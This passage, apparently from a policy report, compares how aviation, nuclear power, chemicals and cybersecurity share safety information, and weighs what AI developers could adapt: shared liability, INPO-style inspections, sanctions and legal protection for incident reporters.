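| Aviation | Strong | Some, through fear of flying and new rules | None of whether people report; the FAA inspects airlines separately | None for staying silent | Reporters avoid FAA penalties for honest mistakes |
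| Nuclear power | Mostly weak | Strong, partly through shared liability | INPO teams, with staff from other operators | Poor ratings, higher insurance costs, suspension; the NRC can close a plant | Courts have let the NRC keep volunteered INPO reports secret |
| Chemicals | Moderate to strong | Strong after Bhopal | Self-assessment, later outside auditors | Expulsion, unused in the first decade | No special protection |
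| Cybersecurity centers | Strong within some industries | Varies with the attack | Usually none | Usually none for failing to contribute | Sharing of cyber threat information, while the 2015 law lasts |
| AI developers | Strong | Uncertain | Outside assessors at some companies | None published for failing to share | Some cyber threat information |

AI developers compete most like airlines, which fight for the same passengers but still share safety information. But airlines mostly buy their aircraft from the same few manufacturers, and a warning about a confusing navigation chart reveals nothing about how an airline sets fares or plans routes. An AI developer designs the product it sells, so its incident records are much closer to its trade secrets. Aviation therefore shows that rivals can share information about hazards, but it is weaker evidence about whether they would share details of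 their own technology.

It is still uncertain how much one AI developer's accident would hurt the others. Nuclear operators stood to lose money as well as public support from each other's accidents, because the law made each operator contribute to the costs. AI developers have no comparable arrangement. A shared fund would give them a stronger reason to warn each other, though the companies with the best safety records would probably object to insuring the rest.

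AI developers would find it hard to copy the nuclear industry's inspection model directly. INPO can send one operator's engineers into another's plant because they would learn few commercial secrets there. An OpenAI engineer who spent two years on loan to a body inspecting Anthropic would learn a great deal that OpenAI could use. Evaluators such as METR avoid that problem, but no assessor regularly scores all the leading developers on one scale, the way INPO scores nuclear plants.

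Sanctions are also weaker in AI. The Frontier Model Forum could presumably exclude a member that never contributed, but that company could keep selling its models. A nuclear operator that lost INPO's support would have to answer to its insurer and to a regulator that can shut down its plant. King and Lenox point out that antitrust law often restricts the penalties competitors can impose on each other, and suggest that informed outsiders impose them instead. For AI developers, those outsiders could be a government agency, an insurer or large customers that insist on certification.

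Aviation and nuclear power offer their most specific lessons on legal protection. In 1992 a federal appeals court allowed the NRC to withhold reports that INPO had given it voluntarily, because INPO did not normally release them to the public. The ruling is relevant to the worry that Chris Meserole raised before Congress, but later decisions have changed the test, and a developer would still need legal advice on its own case.

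The FAA's waiver would be harder to adapt. It works because pilots fear losing their licenses, and AI engineers don't have licenses. An engineer who reported a near miss to an outside body would worry more about being fired or sued for breaking a confidentiality agreement. An AI version of ASRS would therefore have to protect reporters mainly from their employers.
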